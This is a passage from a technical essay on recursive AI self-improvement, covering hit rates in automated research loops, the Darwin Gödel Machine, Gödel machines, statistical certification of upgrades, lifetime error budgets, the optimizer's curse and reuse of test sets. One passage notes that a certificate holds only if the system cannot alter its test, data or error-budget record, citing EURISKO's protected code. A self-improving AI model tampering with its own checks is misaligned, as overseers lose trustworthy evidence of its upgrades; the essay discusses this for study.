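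A trial on a small model can therefore overstate the benefit of an optimiser whose advantage shrinks as models grow, and understate the benefit of an architecture whose advantage increases. The second error may do more harm to a self-improving system, because the rare upgrades that matter most could look ordinary when it tests them. Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that if better algorithms work mainly at large scale, a sudden leap in their quality won't have its full benefit until there is enough compute to use them.

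### Success rates in online experiments

Experiments on large websites provide a comparison from outside machine learning that is cleaner in some ways. Companies show a change to a random share of visitors and compare the results with everyone else's, which guarantees a fair baseline. Ron Kohavi, who ran such experiments at Microsoft, reported that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved their target measure. Another third made no clear difference, and the rest made the measure worse. In their 2020 book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu put the success rate at Google and Bing nearer 10 to 20%, and attribute the lower figure to how thoroughly those products had already been optimised.

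Engineers had thought each of these ideas worth building. Visitors' behaviour is not much like a neural network's error, so the exact rates don't transfer to AI research. The drop in the rate for well-optimised products is more worrying for recursive self-improvement, because a system that keeps improving itself becomes increasingly well optimised.

### Hit rates inside automated loops

The best-known automated loop is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An AI agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures its prediction error on held-out text. It keeps the edit if the error falls and undoes it if the error rises. Over two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026).

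Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a model with twice as many layers. The newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Karpathy had thought the project, nanochat, was already well tuned. Before autoresearch existed, entries on nanochat's leaderboard had gone from 3.04 to 2.76 hours in one week. The gains carried over to a larger model, though still a fairly small one. Because Karpathy applied the changes together, the result doesn't show how many of the 20 helped.

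Two other records allow a similar count. Garry's List reproduces a chart from an autoresearch run with 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. *AutoScientists* (2026), in which a team of agents worked on the same kind of task, reports 75 experiments and 8 kept. Both count the unmodified starting program as a kept experiment, so the table excludes that program.

| Source | Changes tried | Changes kept | Share kept |
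|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | 700 | 20 | 3% |
| Garry's List | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| *AutoScientists* | 74 | 7 | 9% |

These shares probably overstate the base rate, since some edits pass a short test by luck. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), a new architecture seemed to win throughout training, but its margin came from one favourable random seed. The same project had earlier picked a winning design with several added parts. When the researchers removed those parts, one removal made no difference and two improved the model, with perplexity falling from 14.79 to 13.97.

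Many of the edits that autoresearch kept were changes to settings such as the learning rate. Human researchers often neglected this tuning in their baselines, so automated loops may make one common source of false claims rarer. Agents can also find improvements beyond better settings. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents improved 20 published scientific models, ten of which their creators had already tuned. An ordinary automatic search over the settings recovered only a small part of the agents' gains.

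A system can also raise its hit rate by predicting which ideas will work before it tests them. *Rehearse* (2026) ran loops of 100 experiments on Karpathy's training task. An agent that proposed one idea at a time and ran it reduced the error by 7.1% on average. Proposing several ideas and running the first did no better, at 6.9%, but predicting which idea would work best and running that one gave 8.4%. This modestly supports Yudkowsky's view that a better reasoner would waste fewer trials.

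### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Autoresearch improves a model other than the one that does the research. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that comes closer to improving itself. It starts with a simple coding agent, made of a language model that never changes and code that gives the model tools. The agent studies its own failures on a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The researchers then test the new version and add it to an archive, from which the program picks the next version to modify.

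After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The final score on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search was 38%, so part of the apparent gain did not carry over to the full benchmark.

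The program discarded any version that failed to run or could no longer edit code, but it kept many that scored worse than their parents, including two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent. A stricter rule that kept only versions scoring higher than their parents would have discarded those two and lost everything built on them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the newest working version, a bad change made later improvements harder to achieve. A low rate of real improvements therefore does less harm to a system that can return to earlier versions.

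Much of the gain remained when the language model or the benchmark changed. With a newer language model, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20%.

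### Research without a score

All these loops had a numerical score to improve. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that self-improvement works where a system can check its answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it can't. Much AI research is harder to check, because somebody has to decide what to measure and what result would settle the question.

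In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers that had not yet been published. They gave the agents six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips, and asked for a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original researchers graded the results on a scale of 1 to 6, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

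The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was the weak point. They began with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human researchers, but within ten hours they had dropped the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. They may have been wrong to reject many of these. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed. The agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults that the humans later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

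Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own approach to the question in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading AI companies comes from open-ended research and how much from raising well-defined scores.

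### The price of a low hit rate

These records support the premise well. In most of them, the majority of ideas failed, and many of the accepted ones were worth less than their inventors thought. People who think testing takes few resources can accept all of this. AI became thousands of times more efficient in a decade even though researchers were comparing their results against weak baselines and publishing gains that didn't transfer. If each trial uses resources *c* and a fraction *p* of ideas are real improvements, finding one takes *c*/*p* on average, so a low *p* raises the resources needed for each gain but doesn't stop the gains.

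How much this matters depends on *c*. Autoresearch needed 35 experiments for each change it kept, or about three hours at five minutes each. If each experiment were a three-week training run, doing 35 in a row would take two years. A developer could run them at the same time, but would need 35 times as many chips.

Past progress is also weaker evidence for a self-sustaining loop than it looks, because the resources for trials kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models rose about fourfold a year. Without such growth, a loop can't make up for a falling share of good proposals by running more trials, and there are signs that the share does fall. The one-idea-at-a-time agent in *Rehearse* made 3.3 points of its 7.1% improvement in the first 30 experiments and the other 3.8 in the next 70, so each later experiment gained about half as much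 on average. If the share of good proposals drops from one in ten to one in 35, a system must run three and a half times as many trials to find upgrades at the same pace, unless it also gets better at guessing which ones will work.

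## How much evidence it takes to accept one upgrade

The resources a trial requires depend partly on how sure the developer wants to be before adopting an upgrade. The strictest standard is a mathematical proof that the upgrade helps. The usual alternative is a statistical test, in which the developer runs the old and new versions on the same items and adopts the new one if its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

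### Proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program works on its task by any ordinary method. Another, the proof searcher, generates possible rewrites and tries to prove theorems about them. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Computing time, including time spent searching for proofs, counts against the utility.

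The machine rewrites its code once it has proved that doing so now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. If it waits, the proof searcher keeps running and may find something better, so the proof already compares the rewrite with waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice open to it, given its axioms and initial search method. The proof also covers the rewrite's effect on later rewrites, which would answer the objection from the EURISKO discussion that testing a successor requires an endless chain of tests.

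Some of these proofs are easy. The machine only has to show which option has the higher utility, without calculating either value. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, a short argument may be enough.

Proof is much harder when the benefit depends on data. Suppose the rewrite is a new rule for training a neural network to predict text. The machine would need axioms about human writing that are strong enough to imply how billions of weights will behave after training on it, and nobody knows how to write such axioms. The axioms can include probabilities, so chance is not the obstacle. In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Yin and colleagues attribute the problem to the difficulty of obtaining a suitable model and proof for changes to complex learning systems.

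Better axioms cannot remove every limit. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some real improvements. Time is probably the tighter limit in practice. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and each program's share of the time shrinks exponentially with its length. If the programming language has ten instructions and the right program is 30 instructions long, its share is one part in 10³⁰. Schmidhuber's guarantee about the speed of the search ignores constant factors like this one, although the machine could reduce them if it first proved that a faster search was worth installing.

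A Gödel machine with true axioms would never wrongly accept an upgrade, but it would probably reject almost every upgrade that AI developers have ever adopted. According to *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, no practical implementation existed in 2006. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that versions became feasible when powerful language-model agents arrived. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the Gödel machine's proof requirement with testing.

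### Testing old against new on the same items

Wu and colleagues still require a certificate before a system adopts any upgrade, but their certificate is statistical. The developer first fixes the old and new versions and the scoring rule, then draws fresh test items at random and runs both versions on each item. If answers are either right or wrong, an item scores +1 when only the new version is right, −1 when only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The developer adopts the new version if the average score is above zero by more than a margin that allows for luck.

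Wu and colleagues show that the test is reliable enough if the number of paired items, *n*, satisfies

*n* > (2/*μ*²) × (√ln(1/*α*) + √ln(1/*β*))²

Here *μ* is the true gain (0.02 for a gain of 2 percentage points), *α* is the highest acceptable probability of accepting an upgrade that is no improvement, *β* is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting an upgrade whose true gain is *μ*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from limits on how far chance can move the average. With probability at least 1 − *α*, chance raises the average by no more than √(2 ln(1/*α*)/*n*), and with probability at least 1 − *β*, it lowers the average by no more than √(2 ln(1/*β*)/*n*). The test can keep both error probabilities within *α* and *β* if the true gain is larger than the sum of these two amounts.

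With *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.1, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 53,000 paired items, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 211,000. Halving the gain quadruples the number of items because the formula divides by *μ*².

These numbers are sufficient but often far more than necessary, because the formula assumes that results vary as much as possible. Two versions of a system usually score the same on most items, so the average difference between them varies much less. Suppose they differ on 10% of items and the new version is 2 points better. By a standard approximation, about 2,100 items then give the same error rates. A smaller upgrade may also change fewer answers. If a 1-point gain comes with disagreement on 5% of items, the developer needs about 4,300 items, twice as many as before. It would need four times as many if disagreement stayed at 10%.

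A developer can also use fewer test items by stopping when the result is clear, but only with a test designed for early stopping. Checking an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping at the first good result makes false acceptances more likely. Wu and colleagues use a test that works like a series of bets. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and, before each item, bets a fixed fraction of the current stake on the new version. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. A developer who accepts the new version only if the stake reaches 1/*α* therefore keeps the false-acceptance rate at or below *α*, however often they check. PACE, a test for self-improving agents, has the same property. None of these guarantees holds if the developer also used the items to choose the candidate.

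### One error budget for many attempts

A 5% false-positive rate is too high for a system that makes many poor proposals. Karpathy's autoresearch run kept about 3% of its edits as improvements. If 30 of 1,000 proposals are real improvements and the test has *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.1, the system adopts about 27 good upgrades and 48 useless ones.

Wu and colleagues therefore set an error budget, *δ*, which is the highest acceptable probability of even one false acceptance over the system's life. The *k*th attempt to confirm an upgrade gets *α* = *δ*/[*k*(*k* + 1)], so the first attempt gets half the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than the budget, however many attempts there are. Failed attempts use up their share too. With a budget of 0.05, the hundredth attempt has *α* = 0.05/(100 × 101), or about one in 200,000, and confirming the 2-point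 gain then takes about 126,000 paired items.

The table applies the formula to later attempts and smaller gains, with *β* = 0.1 throughout.

| Test | 2-point gain | 1-point gain | 0.1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test, *α* = 0.05 | 53,000 | 211,000 | 21 million |
| Hundredth attempt | 126,000 | 503,000 | 50 million |
| Millionth attempt | 249,000 | 994,000 | 99 million |

Shrinking gains therefore increase the required test size far more than growing numbers of attempts do. Going from a single test to the millionth attempt multiplies the number of test items needed by less than five, because the number of attempts enters the formula only through a logarithm. Going from a 2-point gain to a 0.1-point gain multiplies it by 400. A system that makes huge numbers of proposals can thus be strict about each one without needing much larger tests, as long as the good proposals bring large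 gains. If most of its remaining improvements are tiny, it needs much larger tests even if it makes few proposals.

The certificate is also weaker than a Gödel machine's proof. It covers only the average score on the chosen kind of item, and does not establish that the new version will be better at finding the next upgrade. It holds only if the system cannot alter the test, the confirmation data or the record of the error budget. Lenat had to protect part of EURISKO's code for a similar reason.

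### What confirmation achieved in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tried their method on a problem small enough that they could calculate the true effect of every change. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals, and its score was the share of areas it estimated to within a set error. In each of 2,000 runs, the program proposed 40 changes to the number of intervals.

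Wu and colleagues found that the program made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs when it adopted any proposal that did better on a quick sample of eight items. They observed none when it also had to confirm each promising proposal under a lifetime budget of 5%. With confirmation, the average final score rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program used 8.9 times as many evaluations.

That is a small gain for so much testing. A program that rejected every proposal would have scored 47.2%, so the quick sample alone achieved about 94% of the improvement. Its mistakes did limited damage because later proposals could move the number of intervals back. In a second setting, which demanded more accurate answers, the quick sample led to no false acceptances. Both methods scored 61.0% there, but confirmation used about three times as many evaluations.

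The lifetime budget did worse in simulations with invented upgrades. In one, where the best proposals were worth 10 points, an ordinary 5% test for each proposal led to a false acceptance in 3.95% of runs, and the budget cut that to 0.15%. But it also cut the number of good upgrades adopted per run by about three-quarters, from 1.30 to 0.32. Almost all of the false acceptances it prevented were of upgrades that had no effect and so would have done no harm.

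Part of the problem was a cap of 512 items per confirmation. By the tenth attempt, the program's test would accept a 10-point gain only 4.6% of the time, and no test with the same error limit and cap could do so more than 14.6% of the time. By the formula, about 3,700 items would be enough. A strict error limit with too few items mostly produces false rejections, and enough of these can stop a self-improvement loop.

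A trial with a neural network gave a more favourable result. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on 100 categories, then made three candidates by continuing its training at different learning rates. They chose the candidate that did best on development images and compared it with the original on 25,000 fresh draws from a confirmation set. The candidate alone was right 3,941 times and the original alone was right 954 times, a gain of 11.9 points, so they adopted the candidate. They then repeated the process from the new model. The second candidate gained 0.43 points on the development images, but in confirmation it alone was right 401 times and the current model alone was right 405 times, so they kept the current model.

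Each confirmation took about half a minute of computing, compared with 4.1 hours for all the training. The second confirmation was also more sensitive than the formula suggests, because the two models differed on only 3% of the draws. By the same approximation as before, a true gain of 0.43 points would have passed about nine times in ten. Under the formula, that would have required about 1.5 million draws.

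This supports the view that testing takes few resources when the upgrade is a finished model. But certifying one model does not show that the learning rate that produced it will work again. To certify a training procedure, the developer has to compare fresh training runs, and each pair of runs counts as only one paired item. In older experiments that Wu and colleagues report, 30 such pairs showed an average gain of 2.2 points, but a cautious lower bound still allowed for a loss of 66 points. A developer who assumes that results vary little between runs could conclude much more from 30 pairs, but the conclusion would depend on that assumption. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a system that uses a new training rule to build its successors needs evidence that the rule will keep working, and one good model does not provide it.

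### Whether a lifetime budget runs out

Wu and colleagues also prove that some systems with a lifetime error budget will eventually stop accepting upgrades, even if good proposals never run out. Suppose that a proposal with no effect passes attempt *k* with probability at most *α*ₖ, and that these error rates add up to at most *δ* over all attempts. Suppose also that each attempt uses at most a fixed number of fresh comparisons, each won by one version or the other. A real improvement makes favourable results more likely, but with a fixed number of comparisons it can multiply the probability of any set of results by at most some constant *C*, so it passes with probability at most *Cα*ₖ. The expected number of acceptances over all attempts is therefore at most *Cδ*, which is finite, so acceptances eventually stop.

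This limit is of little use for predicting when a real system would stop. With 512 comparisons per attempt, *C* is 2⁵¹², so the bound on the number of acceptances has more than 150 digits. In the simulations, good upgrades were being lost by the tenth attempt, which is a much more practical concern.

A developer can avoid this result by using more comparisons in later attempts. If the gains stay the same size, the number of comparisons per attempt needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, which is why the millionth attempt in the table is still practical. If the gains keep shrinking, the number has to grow much faster. Attempts could also share evidence, but the developer would need to show that the error rates still hold.

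A developer could also change what the budget limits. Instead of requiring a 95% chance that no adopted upgrades are useless, it could accept that, on average, up to 5% of them are. That seems reasonable if useless upgrades do little harm. The developer could also accept upgrades that might be slightly worse than the current version, though small losses could then add up. Starting a new budget every year would also let the developer keep accepting upgrades, but it would give up the original lifetime guarantee.

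### Good upgrades that fail the test

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the drawback of strict checks. A harness is the set of prompts, code and tools around a language model. In the paper's experiment, agents tried to improve a harness for solving data-science programming problems while the model, GPT-5.4 mini, stayed the same. They produced 288 candidates in 72 groups of four. A candidate passed only if its gains on tasks the agent had failed were worth at least 5 points overall, with statistical confidence, and it didn't lose too many tasks the agent had solved. Each decision used 48 validation tasks.

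Only two candidates passed, and the system adopted both. Cai and colleagues then ran every working candidate three times on each of 56 separate audit tasks. Judged by their average results, 95 of the 288 candidates met the target, and 45 of the 72 groups had at least one that did. These averages were noisy too, so some of the 95 probably met the target by luck. But closer analysis of three promising rejected candidates confirmed that one was a real improvement. It succeeded in 89 of 168 audit runs (53%), compared with 56 (33%) for the existing agent. In validation, its gains on failed tasks had been worth an estimated 14.6 points, but the system rejected it because, with only 48 tasks, the lower confidence bound was 3.8 points, short of the required 5.

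Cai and colleagues also prove that checking must take more test runs as an agent approaches a perfect score. If *u* is the gap between its current score and a perfect one, the number of runs needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/*u*. For one method that they show to be sufficient, the number of tasks and the number of runs on each task both grow roughly as 1/*u*², so the total number of runs grows roughly as 1/*u*⁴. Narrowing the gap from 10 points to 1 therefore raises the worst-case minimum about tenfold, and multiplies the number of runs for that method by about 10,000. A developer who has a harder set of tasks could use it to widen the gap again.

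The acceptance rule can also stop progress too early. One rule that Cai and colleagues analyse sets aside a fixed allowance for losses on tasks that the agent already solves. Once the remaining gains are smaller than that allowance, the rule rejects every candidate, even one with no losses. A rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can accept further upgrades.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on Wu and colleagues' method to decide which changes an agent may make to its harness. When the evidence for a change is too weak, the agent keeps its old harness, and Sengupta accepts that it may rationally do so indefinitely. The agent can still keep a good solution to the user's task while rejecting the harness that produced it. Sengupta does not prove that the method remains safe when an agent's own changes affect the data used to judge it.

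Sengupta left this check out of the live tests because it took too long. Those tests used 52 software problems. A set of other mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another, each in a single run. Even if the new versions lost none of the problems that the old ones had solved, luck alone would produce four wins and no losses one time in 16, and five wins and no losses one time in 32. Under a lifetime budget of 5%, even the first attempt allows a false acceptance only one time in 40, so neither result would pass.

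## Why the best-scoring candidate disappoints

The calculations above mostly concern a single candidate that the developer chooses before testing. A self-improvement loop often tests many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, which adds another error even if every score is a fair measurement. A candidate can score well because it is good or because it was lucky, and the top scorer among many has usually been somewhat lucky.

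Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the errors for each option average zero, the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

The effect is easiest to see when all the options are equally good. If each is worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates averages about 0.85. The highest of 30 averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Someone who picks the option with the highest of 30 estimates therefore expects a gain of about 2, on average, but gets zero.

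The disappointment shrinks as the gaps between the options' true values grow. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options with different true values. When neighbouring options differed by one standard deviation of the error, the best option won 73% of the time, and the winner fell short of its estimate by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this shortfall as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. When the options differed by three standard deviations, the shortfall was only 0.07 and the best option nearly always won. The curse therefore matters little for an upgrade whose gain is large compared with the error, and much more for a choice between small upgrades.

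### One hundred candidates

If both the true gains and the errors follow a normal distribution, a simple rule corrects a score for luck:

expected true gain = *m* + σₜ²/(σₜ² + σₑ²) × (*x* − *m*)

Here *x* is the candidate's measured gain, *m* is the average true gain of all candidates, σₜ is the standard deviation of the true gains, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If the fraction is 0.2, a developer should expect only a fifth of a candidate's measured lead over the average to be real.

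Suppose a loop tests 100 candidates whose true gains have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The fraction is then 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The table compares two cases. In the first, the average candidate neither helps nor harms the system. In the second, it makes the system 1 point worse, as one might expect of arbitrary edits to a system that already works well.

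| | *m* = 0 | *m* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates that are real improvements | 50% | 2% |
| Winner's average score | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Winner's average true gain | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| Chance that the winner is a real improvement | 89% | 17% |

In the first case, the winner delivers only a fifth of the gain its score indicated, but adopting it still helps. In the second, adopting the winner usually makes the system worse, even though it beat 99 other candidates and appeared to gain almost 2 points. The test is equally accurate in both cases, so whether the optimizer's curse merely disappoints the developer or harms the system depends on the base rate. A base rate of 2% is plausible, given that Karpathy's autoresearch kept only about 3% of its edits.

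By the same rule, a candidate in the second case is worth adopting only if it scores above +4, which hardly ever happens among 100 candidates. Testing more candidates would help very slowly, since the loop would need more than 100,000 of them before the average winner broke even. More accurate tests would help faster. If the error comes from a limited number of test items, testing each candidate on about seven times as many items would be enough for the average winner to break even.

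A remedy that takes less testing is to retest only the winner, on new items. Cutting the error to a quarter takes 16 times as many items, so retesting one candidate this accurately adds 16% to the work of testing the original 100. This prevents most of the harm, but it doesn't make the candidates any better. Even with perfect retesting, each round of 100 candidates would bring an average gain of only 0.04 points in the second case, compared with 0.58 in the first. The low base rate would slow progress by a factor of 14 even with no false acceptances.

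The developer also needs to know which case applies, and the losing candidates' scores can help. If the errors are independent, the average of all 100 scores will usually be within about 0.2 points of *m*, easily close enough to tell 0 from −1. A loop that records only its successes loses this information. The spread of the true gains is harder to estimate. In this example, 100 scores would not reliably show that the true gains differed at all.

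The correction can also change which candidate a developer should choose. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box holds exactly the 50 coins on its label. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their estimates are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest estimate gets 45 coins instead of 50. Similarly, an upgrade that gained 1.5 points in a long test may be better than one that gained 2 points in a short test.

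The normal distribution may be a poor fit for AI research, where a few changes seem to have produced most of the progress. Suppose most candidates are worth about zero but one is a breakthrough worth 10 points. The rule above would reduce a score of +10 to an expected gain of +2, which is far too low. A developer who expects occasional breakthroughs should trust very high scores more than the rule suggests, and should respond to the curse by retesting a surprising winner rather than discarding it.

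A lucky winner can also keep better successors from being accepted. In the first case, the winner scores +2.8, but its true gain is +0.56. If the loop keeps +2.8 as the score to beat, a successor that is truly one point better than the winner will beat it only about one time in nine. Measuring the current version again alongside each new candidate avoids this false rejection but requires more test runs.

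### Using the same test items again

So far each candidate's luck has been independent of the others'. But developers often use the same held-out set for every round, because new items take work to write and grade. The scores from one round then influence the next round's proposals, and the system can gradually adapt to the quirks of those items.

If a thousand answer sheets for a held-out set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions are filled in by coin flips, the best sheet will score about 55% by luck. A question-by-question majority vote among the roughly 500 sheets that scored above 50% will score about 71% on the held-out set, but it will still have a 50% chance of being right on any new question. The vote scores higher because each sheet's score gives a little information about the answers, and the vote combines that information. A loop that keeps each edit that raised the score, and builds the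 next edit on top of it, can do a weaker version of this without anyone intending it.

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) uses Freedman's paradox to illustrate the problem. An analyst picks, from hundreds of foods, those that best predict blood pressure, then fits a model to the same data using only those foods. The model can look convincing even if none of the foods has any effect. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed a method that lets analysts check many results on one held-out set. The analyst works on separate training data and consults the held-out set only through a program that limits how much each answer reveals.

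In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar protection for machine-learning competitions. Their leaderboard shows a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This defeats the coin-flip trick, which depends on learning which sheets scored slightly above 50%. A self-improvement loop could use the same rule, but real improvements smaller than the margin would not show up in the score.

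### PACE and agents that edit their own prompts

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured what happens when an agent repeatedly applies the rule "keep it if the score rose". The agents were small Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their weights stayed fixed, and each agent could change only its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every task. In each round, another language model proposed one edit to the prompt, and the agent then attempted the same 40 school maths problems. ZayxShawn counted an accepted edit as false if accuracy stayed the same or fell on a separate set of 120 problems, which were not used to select edits.

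In the first experiment, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would bring a large real gain. Under the simple rule, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent accepted 3.4 edits per run, of which 42% were false, and the 3-billion-parameter agent accepted 3.0, of which 30% were false. Between 10 and 33% of the accepted edits lowered accuracy.

The second experiment had no planted improvement, and the agents' answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next, as they do in ordinary use. The simple rule now accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false. The smallest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The middle one lost 3.1 on average, but its results varied so much between runs that the loss may have been chance. The largest lost nothing.

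PACE replaces the simple rule with a betting test like that of Wu and colleagues. For each problem that only one of the two prompts solves, it bets half its current stake on the new prompt, and it accepts the edit if the stake grows from 1 to 20. When the planted gain was available, PACE accepted only that improvement. Without it, PACE accepted at most 0.3 edits per run on average, and accuracy stayed within a point of its starting value.

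This caution also saved work, because PACE stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. The middle agent needed 1,712 comparisons per run instead of 2,080, about 18% fewer. This counts against the claim that careful checking must slow a loop down. But the saving came in an experiment where a huge gain was available, because removing the bad instruction raised the middle agent's accuracy by about 57 points. The fastest way for the stake to pass 20 is eight wins in a row. If each of the 40 problems counts once, an edit must therefore solve at least eight problems (a fifth of the set) that the old prompt failed, so an edit that raised accuracy by 2 points would almost never pass.

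In a version with a smaller planted gain, this strictness led to a lower final score. The simple rule gained 18 points and PACE gained 14, even though 17% of the edits that the simple rule accepted were harmful. In the first experiment, the middle agent ended up equally accurate under both rules. The largest agent gained 74 points with PACE and 54 without it, but with only five runs, that difference could be due to chance. Most false acceptances in these experiments seem to have wasted effort or made results less predictable without doing lasting damage.

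The evidence comes from a single independent researcher, ZayxShawn, who ran each experiment three to five times on tiny models of one family that could edit only their prompts. A set of 120 problems is too small to show whether an edit changed accuracy by a point or two, so some of the "false" labels may be wrong. Two further sets of tasks, one of them multiple-choice science questions, gave similar results. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE in the first experiment, so comparing versions on the same problems and demanding clear evidence probably matter more than the betting.

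PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance for each candidate separately, to 5% in the main experiments, so false acceptances can still add up over a long run. ZayxShawn argues against correcting for the whole run, partly because that would require knowing the number of tests in advance. The lifetime error budget of Wu and colleagues doesn't require this. ZayxShawn's other objection, that such corrections reject too many good upgrades, is better supported. A method that limited the share of acceptances that were false over the whole run missed the planted improvement completely at its strictest setting.

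### Test sets that survived years of reuse

Reusing test items seems to have done less damage in practice than the coin-flip example suggests, and much of machine learning's progress before 2019 appears to have been real. Researchers had competed for years on the same public test sets when Recht and colleagues (2019) checked two of the most popular, the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by gathering new test images in the same way as the old ones. Models scored lower on the new images, but those that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too.

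In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, published the same year, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for the problem in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public score after every submission and can adapt to it, but they learn their private score only when the competition ends. A public score well above the private one is a sign that competitors have adapted to the public items.

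Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this. They looked most closely at the four accuracy-scored competitions with the most submissions, about 5,900 to 35,000 each. Public and private scores were close in all four. Among the top tenth of submissions, where adaptation should be worst, the scores differed noticeably in two competitions, by about 1 point. The public score was higher in only one of those two. The gaps were often larger than chance alone would explain, so reuse may have had a small effect.

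Test set size explains much of the contrast with PACE. On 40 items, luck moves the score of an agent with 50% accuracy by about 8 points up or down. One of the four Kaggle competitions had almost 60,000 public items, on which luck moves a score by about 0.2 points. Even the luckiest of a million equally good candidates would score only about 1 point above their true accuracy, provided that nobody used the scores to design later candidates. ZayxShawn objects that a larger test set only postpones the problem, but the delay can be very long. The exceptions in the Kaggle data fit this explanation. One competition with a large gap had only 90 public items, and another had about 4,000 items that came from seven people.

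Competing models also tend to make many of the same mistakes, so an unusually easy set of items raises all their scores and changes their ranking less. This helps when a self-improvement loop compares old and new versions, which are often nearly identical. Still, the gains it needs to detect may be only a few tenths of a point, and the Kaggle results cannot rule out errors of that size. An agent that chooses its edits by score alone may also adapt to a test set faster than competitors who have other reasons for their ideas.

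### What changes with language models

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on the reusable holdout, the Ladder and the Kaggle study, discusses this puzzle in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (2026). He argues that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring how good they are. In an essay about the book, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with messy web images to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

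This helps self-improvement, which mainly requires telling whether the new version is better than the old one. A loop can adopt the right upgrade even when the test greatly overestimates the gain. But the designs that Hardt discusses were major steps in image recognition. In the example with 100 candidates, the true differences were only half the size of the measurement error, and the test could not rank the winner correctly against the current version.

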